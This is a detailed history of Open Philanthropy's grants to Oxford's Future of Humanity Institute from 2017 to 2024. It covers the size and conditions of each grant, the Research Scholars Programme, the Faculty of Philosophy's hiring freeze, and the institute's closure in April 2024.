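# Open Philanthropy's funding of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, 2017–2024

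## The institute, the funder and the first large grant, 2005–2017

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects from 2005 to 2024. It was best known for its work on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Its researchers increasingly turned to the risks of artificial intelligence. From 2017 its main funder was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to FHI, of £1,620,452, in March 2017 and a much bigger award in 2018. It later funded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a team that began inside FHI and left Oxford in 2021.

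### An institute on short-term money

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it was enough to pay a few researchers for three years, as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). FHI sat within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty), which employed its staff and administered its money. FHI also belonged to the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary body that Martin funded.

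Bostrom wanted to free his researchers from ordinary academic duties, and they did not have to teach. They worked at first mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about what might follow if machines came to far surpass human intelligence. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which dates the large rise in the institute's funding to the book's success.

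FHI's funding was modest before then. Sandberg attributes 60% of its 2005–2016 funding to the Oxford Martin School, 20% to the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% to private donors. The amounts below also come from Sandberg.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
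| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | 2015 | €2 million |

The first four rows total about £4.2 million, less than £400,000 a year, and they alone produce the 60/20/20 split. So the percentages leave out both 2015 awards and an EU-funded project on human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008.

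The two 2015 awards made up well over half the total of those four rows. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, was distributing money from Musk and Open Philanthropy. The largest item in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* is $1.5 million for a strategic research centre under Bostrom. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes this as a joint grant to FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Sandberg's $1.8 million seems to include all of it and two smaller FLI grants to the FHI researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans. The European Research Council awarded Bostrom its €2 million that August for a project on decisions about catastrophic threats.

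By the end of 2016 FHI had around 24 people, including research associates and support staff. According to its *Annual Review 2016*, that was a third more than a year earlier, and the institute had raised £1.4 million in new pledges during the year.

Nearly all of this money came with a purpose and an end date. An academic funder typically pays for a named project with promised results, and salaries end with the project unless somebody has already won another grant. For the European award, CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, records a commitment to supplement or replace the precautionary principle, the rule that calls for caution while the science is uncertain. Bostrom's team was to work through three case studies, on geoengineering, biotechnology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and machine intelligence. This was close to what FHI wanted to study. Amlin's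 money required research on insurance, which was further from the institute's interests. Staff built a scoring system for the risk that many insurers might rely on the same flawed catastrophe models. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit, and FHI later handed it to another Oxford group.

FHI's staff complained about this openly. Sandberg reprints a comment from one of them, who said that without enough private money "we have to chase academic funding pots", and so do work that was less relevant. The commenter worried that private donors would then hold that work against the institute. In a 2012 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a member of staff said extra money would let the institute hire more people, offer longer contracts, and spend less time writing applications or following the terms of existing grants. He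 thought this would probably lead to more work on AI risk. At the time, FHI was paying Sandberg and his colleague Stuart Armstrong from its small pot of unassigned money until somebody could find grants for them.

Hiring suffered too. Sandberg writes that in the early years, appointment panel members from outside FHI expected candidates to produce work that ordinary academics would recognise. FHI wanted people for subjects without an established discipline, but it had to choose among those who could also pass as conventional scholars.

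### The funder

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), three months after the FHI grant. It changed its name on 18 November 2025.

Open Philanthropy's write-ups use the word "recommending" for grants because the money generally belonged to someone else, usually Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's staff chose the causes, investigated the candidates and set out the reasons. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), for most of its history the organisation worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures. A recommendation was therefore close to a decision. In its own record of the 2017 grant, Good Ventures wrote that Open Philanthropy "awarded" it.

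In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why it was taking up AI. The organisation judged causes by their importance, how neglected they were and whether money could achieve anything. Karnofsky saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI would arrive within 20 years, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. He expected the effects to be good on the whole, but thought a global catastrophe could result if people misused such systems or if the systems pursued badly specified goals in ways their makers could not control. Few funders were paying for work on either risk. His biggest doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so far in advance, but he had come to think that helping a small field grow was worthwhile even if its early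 research came to nothing.

Karnofsky saw few "shovel-ready" opportunities, meaning existing groups that could use funding without taking much of his staff's time, which was scarcer than money. He gave FHI, where Bostrom worked, as his example of an organisation already studying the strategic side of the problem.

By then, Open Philanthropy had indirectly funded some of FHI's work. In 2015 it added $1,186,000 to the FLI grant round from which Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt and Evans received awards. It later estimated that about eight of the 37 winning projects would not have been funded without its contribution, but it did not name them, so it cannot be credited with those particular awards.

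Both organisations were also close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Toby Ord, one of its founders, was a researcher at FHI. Daniel Dewey, who became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, had also worked there. Karnofsky listed these connections as an advantage because they gave his staff access to the people who had thought longest about AI risk. In the same post, he said he worried that they formed an "echo chamber", in which advisers and friends reinforced one another's sense that the cause mattered.

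Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant, had the closest tie of all. He was a research fellow at FHI before he joined Open Philanthropy in 2014, according to his *About Me* page (2025). In the LessWrong discussion in 2012, FHI's staff had named him as someone they would like to hire. He also co-wrote a 2014 FHI report on unprecedented technological risks with Bostrom, Ord and others. So he was assessing a former employer and praising a co-author. Open Philanthropy left all of this out of its write-up of the grant, but it was hardly concealing his history, since 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (October 2017) introduces him as a former FHI fellow. His history with FHI gives readers some reason to discount his praise, but it probably also explains why he knew the institute's weaknesses so well.

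### The grant of March 2017

Open Philanthropy first supported FHI directly in 2016, when it recommended a small grant of £88,922 ($115,652) to hire Piers Millett, a former acting head of the United Nations unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. FHI had no specialist in biosecurity policy, which Open Philanthropy considered a key gap. In Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017), staff explain that they considered the grant part of a larger one, which came later for logistical reasons.

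The larger grant was £1,620,452 ($1,995,425 at the time) in general support, not tied to a project. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), FHI planned to add £1 million to its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the remaining £620,000 or so on new junior staff.

Most of this grant was meant to stay in the bank as reserves, because FHI relied on the grants described above, which arrived in lumps and were hard to predict. FHI was spending about £1 million a year. Its old reserves of £327,000 would have covered roughly four months of that; the new total of £1.327 million would cover sixteen. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher costs £50,000 a year and wants a two-year contract. If FHI signs before knowing whether a grant will come through, it risks £100,000. That is less than 8% of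 the new reserves. It would have been almost a third of the old ones, and a single further bad guess would have left the institute exposed.

Open Philanthropy had two such promises in mind. FHI could make a job offer that did not depend on a pending grant application, and it could assure existing staff that their salaries would continue if one grant ran out before another began. Sandberg and Armstrong had needed this kind of salary cover in 2012.

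Because the institute was growing, its reserve of £1.327 million would last about twelve months rather than sixteen. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* (2017) forecast spending of about £1.3 million for the year. But with pledged income included, FHI expected to stay solvent until early 2020 if it made three more hires and then stopped growing.

The case for the grant began with Bostrom, whom Beckstead thought a particularly original thinker. Beckstead considered *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant product and the best strategic analysis of AI risk yet written, and he saw the chance of increasing Bostrom's output as a key benefit of the grant. He also admired FHI's other researchers for their breadth, their philosophical sophistication and their values, which were in line with effective altruism. FHI was collaborating with Google DeepMind, a leading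 AI company. Their researchers met weekly, and in 2016 Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau had published a method for interrupting certain learning systems without teaching them to resist or seek interruption. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on the strategic questions. FHI was also ready to use the money immediately, which addressed the difficulty Karnofsky had described the year before.

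Open Philanthropy then described the institute's weaknesses, frankly considering that FHI's staff reviewed the write-up before publication. It said that junior researchers received little attention from anyone resembling a principal investigator, the senior scientist who directs a laboratory. Open Philanthropy granted that independence might have benefits, but suspected that with more guidance the researchers would choose better projects or carry them out better. Ough's later reporting supports this in Bostrom's case. Tanya Singh, who joined in 2017, stayed for five years and was at times his executive assistant, told Ough that she had knocked on his office door only seven or eight times.

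The second reservation was about how much extra money could achieve. A large share of FHI's most valuable work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding and who gave junior staff relatively little guidance. The effect of further grants might therefore "scale strongly sublinearly", meaning that twice the money would bring much less than twice the results. This was in tension with the case for the grant, because Bostrom was the main reason to give and his work needed the money least of anyone's at FHI. The part of the grant meant for new posts would go to junior researchers, who lacked supervision. Open Philanthropy did not say how general support would raise Bostrom's output. It would most likely do so by saving him time, since a director with reserves can write fewer grant applications. A commenter in the 2012 discussion had argued that freeing Bostrom and Armstrong from grant-writing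 might be the best use of a donation to FHI. Beckstead and his colleagues said that how Bostrom divided his attention was a deliberate choice and not necessarily an unreasonable one.

FHI also had relatively little experience of policy analysis and advocacy. It was working to change that. In 2016 Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to a committee of the British Parliament, and the institute hired Miles Brundage as a policy researcher. Finally, FHI's technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited, which could reduce its credibility or lead its researchers to miss important points. Open Philanthropy hoped that recent and forthcoming hires would help with this, but such people had other offers. Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher whom FHI hired in 2016, had moved to DeepMind by the end of the year, though he remained an associate of FHI.

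All four reservations concern the institute's people and abilities. Open Philanthropy listed no risk from Oxford, although any new post would have to go through the university's appointment procedures and fit its pay scales.

Open Philanthropy ended its grant page with six questions to ask later: whom FHI had hired and what they had produced, what the institute's most important research had been, whether and how the reserves had been useful, how the collaborations with industrial AI laboratories were going, whether FHI had won other grants, and what Millett had produced. In November 2025 the page still listed these questions without answers, and Open Philanthropy appears to have published no separate evaluation. It had published one for the 2015 FLI round, for which its staff reviewed first-year reports from the eight marginal projects and judged that six had gone fairly well. One probable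 reason for the difference is that it came to publish less about its grants. Coefficient Giving has since written that the "radical transparency" of its early years did not scale as it grew.

FHI's July 2017 update partly answers some of the questions, though it is FHI's own account and dates from only four months after the grant. The quarter's two new staff were an administrator and a web officer. Millett was writing a paper on the cost-effectiveness of measures against biological risks, and joint work with DeepMind was continuing. The most widely reported research was a survey in which AI researchers, taken together, gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years. Open Philanthropy's staff later wrote, in *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, which describes the 2018 award of up to £13.4 million, that the earlier money had helped to pay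 for part of FHI's new AI governance programme. This offers a clue about the reserves.

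## The 2018 award of up to £13.4 million and the grants that followed

In July 2018, sixteen months after its first large grant to FHI, Open Philanthropy recommended a series of awards to the institute worth up to £13,428,434 over three years, more than eight times the 2017 sum. The money was for work on AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy, FHI's term for studying which actions today would do most for the long-term future.

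The University of Oxford announced the gift that October in *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute*, valuing it at up to £13.3 million, with £6 million up front. It was the largest donation the Faculty had ever received. Bostrom compared humanity's technology to a galloping stallion and its wisdom to a foal on unsteady legs, and called the money "a nice apple specifically for the foal".

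Both published figures for the award's maximum are correct, but for different dates. Good Ventures' record, last updated in September 2019, gives £13,328,434. Open Philanthropy revised its own page twice more, in December 2020 and January 2021, and the final version gives £13,428,434, which is £100,000 higher.

### Money that depended on hiring

Open Philanthropy would release the money beyond the first £6 million only on "successful hiring". Under that wording, FHI had to hire before it received the funds. *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), from the Oxford Martin School, described the further funds more loosely as "earmarked for the recruitment of staff", which could also describe money that an institute already holds and keeps until it finds the right person.

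Open Philanthropy did not publish the detailed terms, but in a hypothetical award with £150,000 for a two-year research post, the donor would keep that money until somebody took the job. If nobody did, FHI would get nothing for the post and could not spend the money on something else.

FHI could not employ anyone. Its job description for one of the new posts, *Senior Research Scholar*, has the Faculty of Philosophy's name at the top and offers a 24-month contract at £32,236 to £36,609 a year. The Faculty's hiring decisions therefore determined how quickly the grant money reached FHI. Open Philanthropy's public account of the award does not mention this risk.

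Open Philanthropy promised up to £13.4 million and, by its final figures, committed $12,250,810. The amount FHI spent is a separate figure. Open Philanthropy did not give the exchange rate, but its other FHI-related grants of 2018 and 2020 imply between $1.22 and $1.33 to the pound. At those rates, the commitment was worth between £9.2 million and £10.0 million, or 69% to 75% of the maximum. So between £3.4 million and £4.2 million of the promised money was never committed.

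FHI also spent less than the ceiling, but nobody has published how much it spent. Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant went unspent. He counts the grant as the full £13.3 million, so that part may include money Open Philanthropy never committed.

By September 2019, Open Philanthropy had committed $12,066,809.93 under the award (roughly £9 million to £10 million), or 98.5% of the final figure. Hiring in the first year or so seems to have released £3 million to £4 million on top of the original £6 million. Over the next sixteen months, the total grew by only about $184,000. An obvious explanation is the Faculty's hiring freeze, which began in 2020. Another is that Open Philanthropy made separate grants in 2020, totalling $2.5 million, for scholars and doctoral students whom it might otherwise have funded through the 2018 award.

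### What the money built

The largest parts of the award were for a training programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt and for keeping and recruiting staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The training programme became the Research Scholars Programme, which started in October 2018. FHI's vacancies had attracted plenty of interest, but Sandberg recalls that the applicants often seemed too attached to narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. The programme paid people early in their careers for two years and let them choose most of their own work.

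According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, scholars could do up to four six-week projects a year, each with a supervisor, and in their second year they took on a larger project of three to six months. An adviser met each scholar every fortnight. Scholars picked their own advisory boards, which took part in quarterly reviews of their work. They all had to do some research, but they could also write software, run summer schools or advise governments.

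In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt (2020) explained his aims. He thought effective altruism was short of people who could work out what to do when there were countless possibilities, and he saw research as only one use for that skill. Asked which AI timelines he had in mind, he said he was mainly aiming at a horizon of about 40 years, with about 15 years as a significant secondary target.

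In *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (2020), the programme's project manager reports that nine people started in the first round, from about 150 applicants, and ten in the second, from about 250. FHI planned to take eight more and expected them to start in spring 2021. A member of the selection committee recalled that just under half of the successful candidates had been unknown to everyone on the committee before they applied. This is some reassurance about the echo chamber that Karnofsky worried about, though it also means that more than half were already known to someone on the committee.

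The project manager also published comments from about 11 of the 19 scholars, but warned that they were probably not representative. The scholars most liked the freedom, though several also found it the hardest part. One had managed well with little supervision during a master's degree in mathematics, where it was possible to tell whether a proof was valid. At FHI, the scholar could use any method from any discipline and often could not judge whether the work was going well. Another told applicants to expect "little guidance or structure", and a third scholar missed having senior people in the same subject. These complaints are similar to what Open Philanthropy had written in 2017 about FHI's junior researchers. The advisers and project supervisors partly addressed the problem, but the award also paid for many more junior people to direct their own work.

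It is hard to tell from outside whether the programme did much good. Able people tend to do well wherever they go, so a list of successful former scholars proves little. To account for this, Cotton-Barratt asked scholars what they would have done otherwise and compared them with people who had narrowly missed joining. He had no plans to publish the results, because the numbers were so small that readers might identify individuals. He also described a way the programme might fail, in which scholars did fairly good work but would on average have done more elsewhere, perhaps because ordinary academic pressure is surprisingly good for motivation.

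The public evidence is therefore mostly about where people went and what they wrote. Ten scholars left the programme in autumn 2020, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight. Three had jobs at FHI: Cassidy Nelson as acting co-lead of the biotechnology team, Chris van Merwijk in AI safety and Max Daniel as the programme's new project manager. Ozzie Gooen had a $200,000 grant from another funder to run a research organisation, and Carina Prunkl was moving to Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI.

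FHI selected examples of the scholars' work to illustrate success. They include *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), on how training can produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained it for, and a 2020 study in *Science* of measures against Covid-19 in 41 countries. Both papers had authors from outside the programme, and the *Science* paper had 19 authors in all. The examples show that scholars took part in serious research, but not how much of that research depended on the grant.

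The award also paid for doctoral students. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* offered up to eight full scholarships from the 2019–2020 academic year, with office space at FHI and the chance to join the scholars' programme. FHI chose among applicants who had already won a place in an Oxford department. Sandberg remembers students of law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. Because students are not employees, spending this part of the money probably depended much less on the Faculty's willingness to hire.

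FHI was at its largest just before the pandemic, with around 40 staff as well as interns, summer fellows and visitors. Its offices were so full that Sandberg labels the October 2019 floor plan "the point of maximal density". The institute had clearly grown a great deal since the end of 2016, when it had 24 people, although that count included research associates and so is not strictly comparable. FHI had launched its AI governance team in 2017, before the award helped to enlarge it, and the team eventually became the institute's largest.

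Sandberg credits this expansion to "generous and unrestricted funding". That describes the 2017 general support better than the 2018 award, most of which was earmarked for specific purposes and more than half of which depended on hiring.

### Larger sums and shorter explanations

Open Philanthropy explained its 2017 grant at length but gave the 2018 award one paragraph, which covers only the amounts, the conditions and the uses of the money. Beckstead was again the investigator. Open Philanthropy did not explain there why £13.4 million was the right ceiling or whether FHI had dealt with the earlier reservations. The closest thing to a public argument for the award is Beckstead's comment in Oxford's announcement, in which he praised FHI's "major contributions" and hoped that the funding would expand its work and bring talented new people into the field.

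A better argument was that much of the new money went to teams with their own leaders, including Cotton-Barratt and Allan Dafoe, who ran the AI governance programme. This partly addressed the 2017 worry about FHI's reliance on Bostrom, because the institute could grow without needing more of his attention. Open Philanthropy may well have reasoned this way, but it did not say so publicly.

Open Philanthropy used a different method to set the amounts of three later grants. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. Members read and discussed the grantees' submissions, then each voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, with the option of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set each grant. If three members proposed $1 million, $1.5 million and $3.5 million for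 an organisation, it would receive $2 million, even though two of them had wanted to give less. Open Philanthropy preferred averaging to a majority vote because it left room for individual judgement.

Open Philanthropy said it tried the experiment because it had found it hard to decide how large its grants to effective altruism organisations should be, and because it did not understand each organisation well enough to provide proper oversight, given how much of their funding it supplied. It added that other donors sometimes thought it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had. The committee lasted until February 2022.

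Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*, its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*, which covers two grants totalling £1,298,023, and its write-up of a 2021 grant for FHI's early-career programmes use almost the same sentence. It says that Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups, and that the committee's combined judgement set the amount. For FHI, the only detailed list of pros and cons was from March 2017. The published case for another $5.6 million therefore rested on an analysis that predated the programme receiving most of the money.

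### The grants in full

Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, including a small biosecurity grant from 2016. The list excludes its separate grants to GovAI and for Dafoe's research.

| Awarded | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | $115,652 |
| March 2017 | General support | $1,995,425 |
| July 2018 | Work on global catastrophic risks | $12,250,810 |
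| February 2020 | New doctoral positions | $939,263 |
| May 2020 | Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 |
| April 2021 | Early-career research programmes | $3,121,861 |
| August 2021 | Survey of economists | $30,000 |
| November 2021 | Administration and operations | $400,000 |

The seven grants from 2017 onwards come to $20,323,583, and the 2016 grant brings the total to about $20.4 million. The 2018 award accounts for 60% of that total. These are amounts Open Philanthropy awarded or committed, so they do not show how much FHI spent. After 2018, 93% of the new money was for scholars, doctoral students and other people early in their careers.

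The three 2021 grants, worth about $3.6 million in total, came after the Faculty had begun to freeze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Sandberg gives only the year, 2020, for the start of the freeze, so the two grants made that year could have come before or after it began. The April 2021 grant stands out because Open Philanthropy sent more than $3 million through the university for a programme that employed its scholars through the Faculty. Open Philanthropy's short write-up of the grant does not mention the freeze.

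Open Philanthropy paid the $400,000 for administration to Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that supports effective altruism projects. The foundation acted as a fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing money on FHI's behalf. This is the only grant on the list that Open Philanthropy describes as going through a body other than the university.

The list omits one grant that helped FHI, because the formal recipient was Effective Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave £1.5 million ($1,835,390) towards FHI's office space in Oxford, and Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space* dates the award to December 2022. Adding it would bring the total to about $22.3 million, but FHI shared the offices with several other organisations, so only part of the grant was for FHI.

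## The freeze and the closure of FHI, 2020–2024

The Faculty stopped FHI from hiring staff and raising money. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough 2025), a book chapter that expands on Ough's earlier article, dates this freeze to late 2020. Open Philanthropy had therefore already made both of that year's grants by then. When it helped pay for FHI's offices in December 2022, the institute had far fewer people than at its peak.

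The freeze cannot fully explain why the 2018 award stalled, since new commitments had nearly stopped about a year before it began. The pandemic may have slowed recruitment, but FHI was also having trouble with the Faculty. Sandberg blames the unspent money on the Faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and on the freezes that followed. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were piling up.

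### Money that FHI could not spend

FHI was part of Oxford University and had no legal existence of its own, so a gift to FHI was a gift to the university. Before FHI could use the money to hire a researcher, for example, the university had to accept the gift, and the Faculty's administrators had to release the money into an account that FHI could use. The Faculty then had to agree to the post, a panel that included people from outside FHI had to choose a candidate, and the Faculty had to issue a contract.

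Processing a grant could be slow even after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI's administrators once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small approved grant into the institute's account, which is more than 25 hours of work at five minutes an email. One of them jokingly named this amount of effort "the Oxford".

During the first wave of Covid-19, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project that, according to Sandberg, reached 10,000 users a day and advised officials from several governments. Kulveit wanted to expand it to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for the expansion, but it never happened. Ough reports that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because FHI would have used it to hire outside software engineers.

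Kulveit hoped to warn of the second wave, so the offer probably came in mid-2020, before the freeze. If so, the university's ordinary procedures were enough to stop the project. Kulveit blamed the difference between how fast a pandemic moves and how fast academic institutions process grants. He began to worry that the same thing would happen with other risks FHI studied.

The freeze turned these delays into a general halt, and a large part of the 2018 award was still unspent when FHI closed. Neither Oxford nor Open Philanthropy has said publicly what happened to it. The part that Open Philanthropy never committed presumably stayed with Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy may have taken back some of the money that Oxford had received but FHI had not used, or agreed to another use for it, since a university normally needs a donor's agreement to spend a restricted gift on something else. FHI may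 also have spent some of the award on salaries in its last years.

### From the freeze to the closure

The freeze shocked FHI's staff, although some had anticipated it. In 2019 they had listed threats to the institute's survival in a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and at least one person mentioned a hiring freeze.

The Faculty's ban covered research scholars as well as staff, so FHI could not take on the new scholars it had planned for spring 2021, even though Open Philanthropy's grant for early-career programmes arrived that April.

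FHI's reliance on short contracts left it badly exposed to the freeze. Because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, FHI gave people contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's estimate, offered an extension to about 30% of them. This worked well while the institute could replace those who left. Without new hires, a group of 40 people on three-year contracts would shrink to about 12 within three years at that rate. The Faculty occasionally relaxed the freeze after negotiations, which slowed the decline, but people also left before their contracts ended, and the whole AI governance team left in 2021.

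FHI tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor, who runs the university, to give the institute more autonomy. FHI's staff told Ough that this "did not go down well". Open Philanthropy had given the Faculty its largest ever donation, and FHI now wanted the same donor to persuade the university to loosen the Faculty's control. Universities have good reasons to keep donors out of such decisions. The request also risked annoying the people whose permission FHI would still need if the request failed.

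In August 2021 Cotton-Barratt resigned. He wrote a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies, praising him as an intellectual leader but criticising him as a manager. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university. The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it well-meaning, but told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year". Cotton-Barratt said in 2024 that he had hoped it would help FHI to improve.

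Running what was left of FHI became exhausting. Tanya Singh sometimes worked 22-hour days, and when she left in June 2022 the institute had only as many staff as when she arrived in 2017. The Faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who worked a fraction of her hours. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its website. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant for administration was evidently not enough to reverse the decline.

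In the summer of 2022, some of FHI's staff travelled to the Bahamas to meet people around Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who was planning to give large sums to causes like theirs. The trip gave them new hope. Bankman-Fried's business collapsed that autumn amid a huge fraud, which damaged the reputation of effective altruism and of organisations close to it, including FHI.

The next scandal was about an email that Bostrom had sent to an online mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear such a statement. Émile P. Torres, a former supporter of FHI's ideas who had become a prominent critic, found the email. Bostrom learned that Torres was likely to publish it, so he released it himself on 9 January 2023, with an apology in which he called it "disgusting"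 and repudiated it. He said he had also apologised within 24 hours of sending it. But in the new apology he discussed the causes of differences in cognitive ability, and wrote that he had no expertise on whether genes contributed to differences between groups. This drew further criticism, including from some FHI staff.

The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do FHI work. According to Ough's sources, the university would not discuss the institute's future with his staff because this was a matter for the director. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that the university accepted his apology as sincere, and he returned to work.

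Throughout this period, senior staff looked for ways to save FHI. They considered appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could direct the research without managing the institute. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university, but were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. The plan to move to the Faculty of Physics got as far as discussions with that faculty. FHI's staff suspected the philosophers of sabotaging it, though Ough gives no evidence beyond their suspicion.

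In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The contracts were short and would soon expire, so it did not have to dismiss anyone. In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April. Toby Ord, who gave the eulogy at a gathering in a pub, called its death "over-determined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

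Bostrom told Ough that the closure came as a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to let FHI "bleed out". Before the announcement, barkbellowroar, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that Bostrom's website described FHI in the past tense. Bostrom had written there that other organisations now supported this kind of work and that FHI had "basically served out its purpose", though he also complained about the Faculty's bureaucracy.

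### Why Oxford closed it

Most of the testimony comes from people who worked at FHI. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, declined to comment to Ough. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with the same statement it gave the Oxford Times. In it, a spokesperson said that Oxford regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI as a result. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes a spokesperson who called the decision "difficult" and thanked the researchers. Neither statement explains what was wrong with FHI's existing structure.

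Bostrom says the university told him, more specifically, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. This is plausible, given that one small grant had involved 308 emails. But the hiring freeze had also prevented FHI from building its own administrative staff, so the Faculty was partly responsible for the shortage. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about the future of AI. This suggests that the Faculty was willing to house this kind of research if other people did it, though the stated reason could still be true, since a new lab may be much easier to run than FHI was.

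Former staff mostly believe the Faculty deliberately obstructed them. All those Ough interviewed for his 2024 article thought it had intended the freeze and other measures to throttle FHI's work. Several said relations had worsened after Timpson's arrival. Bostrom complained of rules that seemed to exist only "to throw sand into the gears", and Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The best evidence for this view is the undisputed fact that FHI had plenty of money for new posts and the Faculty still would not let it fill them. However, staff could see the effects of the Faculty's decisions without knowing the reasons. The Faculty might instead have restricted hiring and fundraising because it was overworked and every new grant and employee meant more work. Some people suggested to Ough that jealousy and personal grudges were involved, but these are guesses.

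Much of the evidence against FHI also comes from its own staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who went on to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He worked there well before Timpson became chair, so the poor relations cannot have started with Timpson. Sandberg, who otherwise criticises the Faculty harshly, admits that "we did not invest enough in university politics and sociality". He adds that FHI made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university and did not reorganise itself well enough as it grew. These admissions deserve more weight than either side's accusations, because the people making them were fond of FHI and had little to gain.

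The individual offences were small. The Faculty reproved staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, which left the Faculty paying the monthly bill. These offences hardly justify closing an institute, but they help explain why the Faculty's administrators might have been unwilling to do FHI favours. Bostrom, by all accounts, spent little time keeping them friendly. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was a good quality in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute with political problems to handle.

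Better manners might not have resolved the conflict, because FHI and the Faculty wanted different things. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom said the Faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them 40 years later. FHI wanted to recruit quickly, from many disciplines, for subjects that might change in a few years. Sandberg says it was almost impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. Ough adds that FHI had outgrown the body that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

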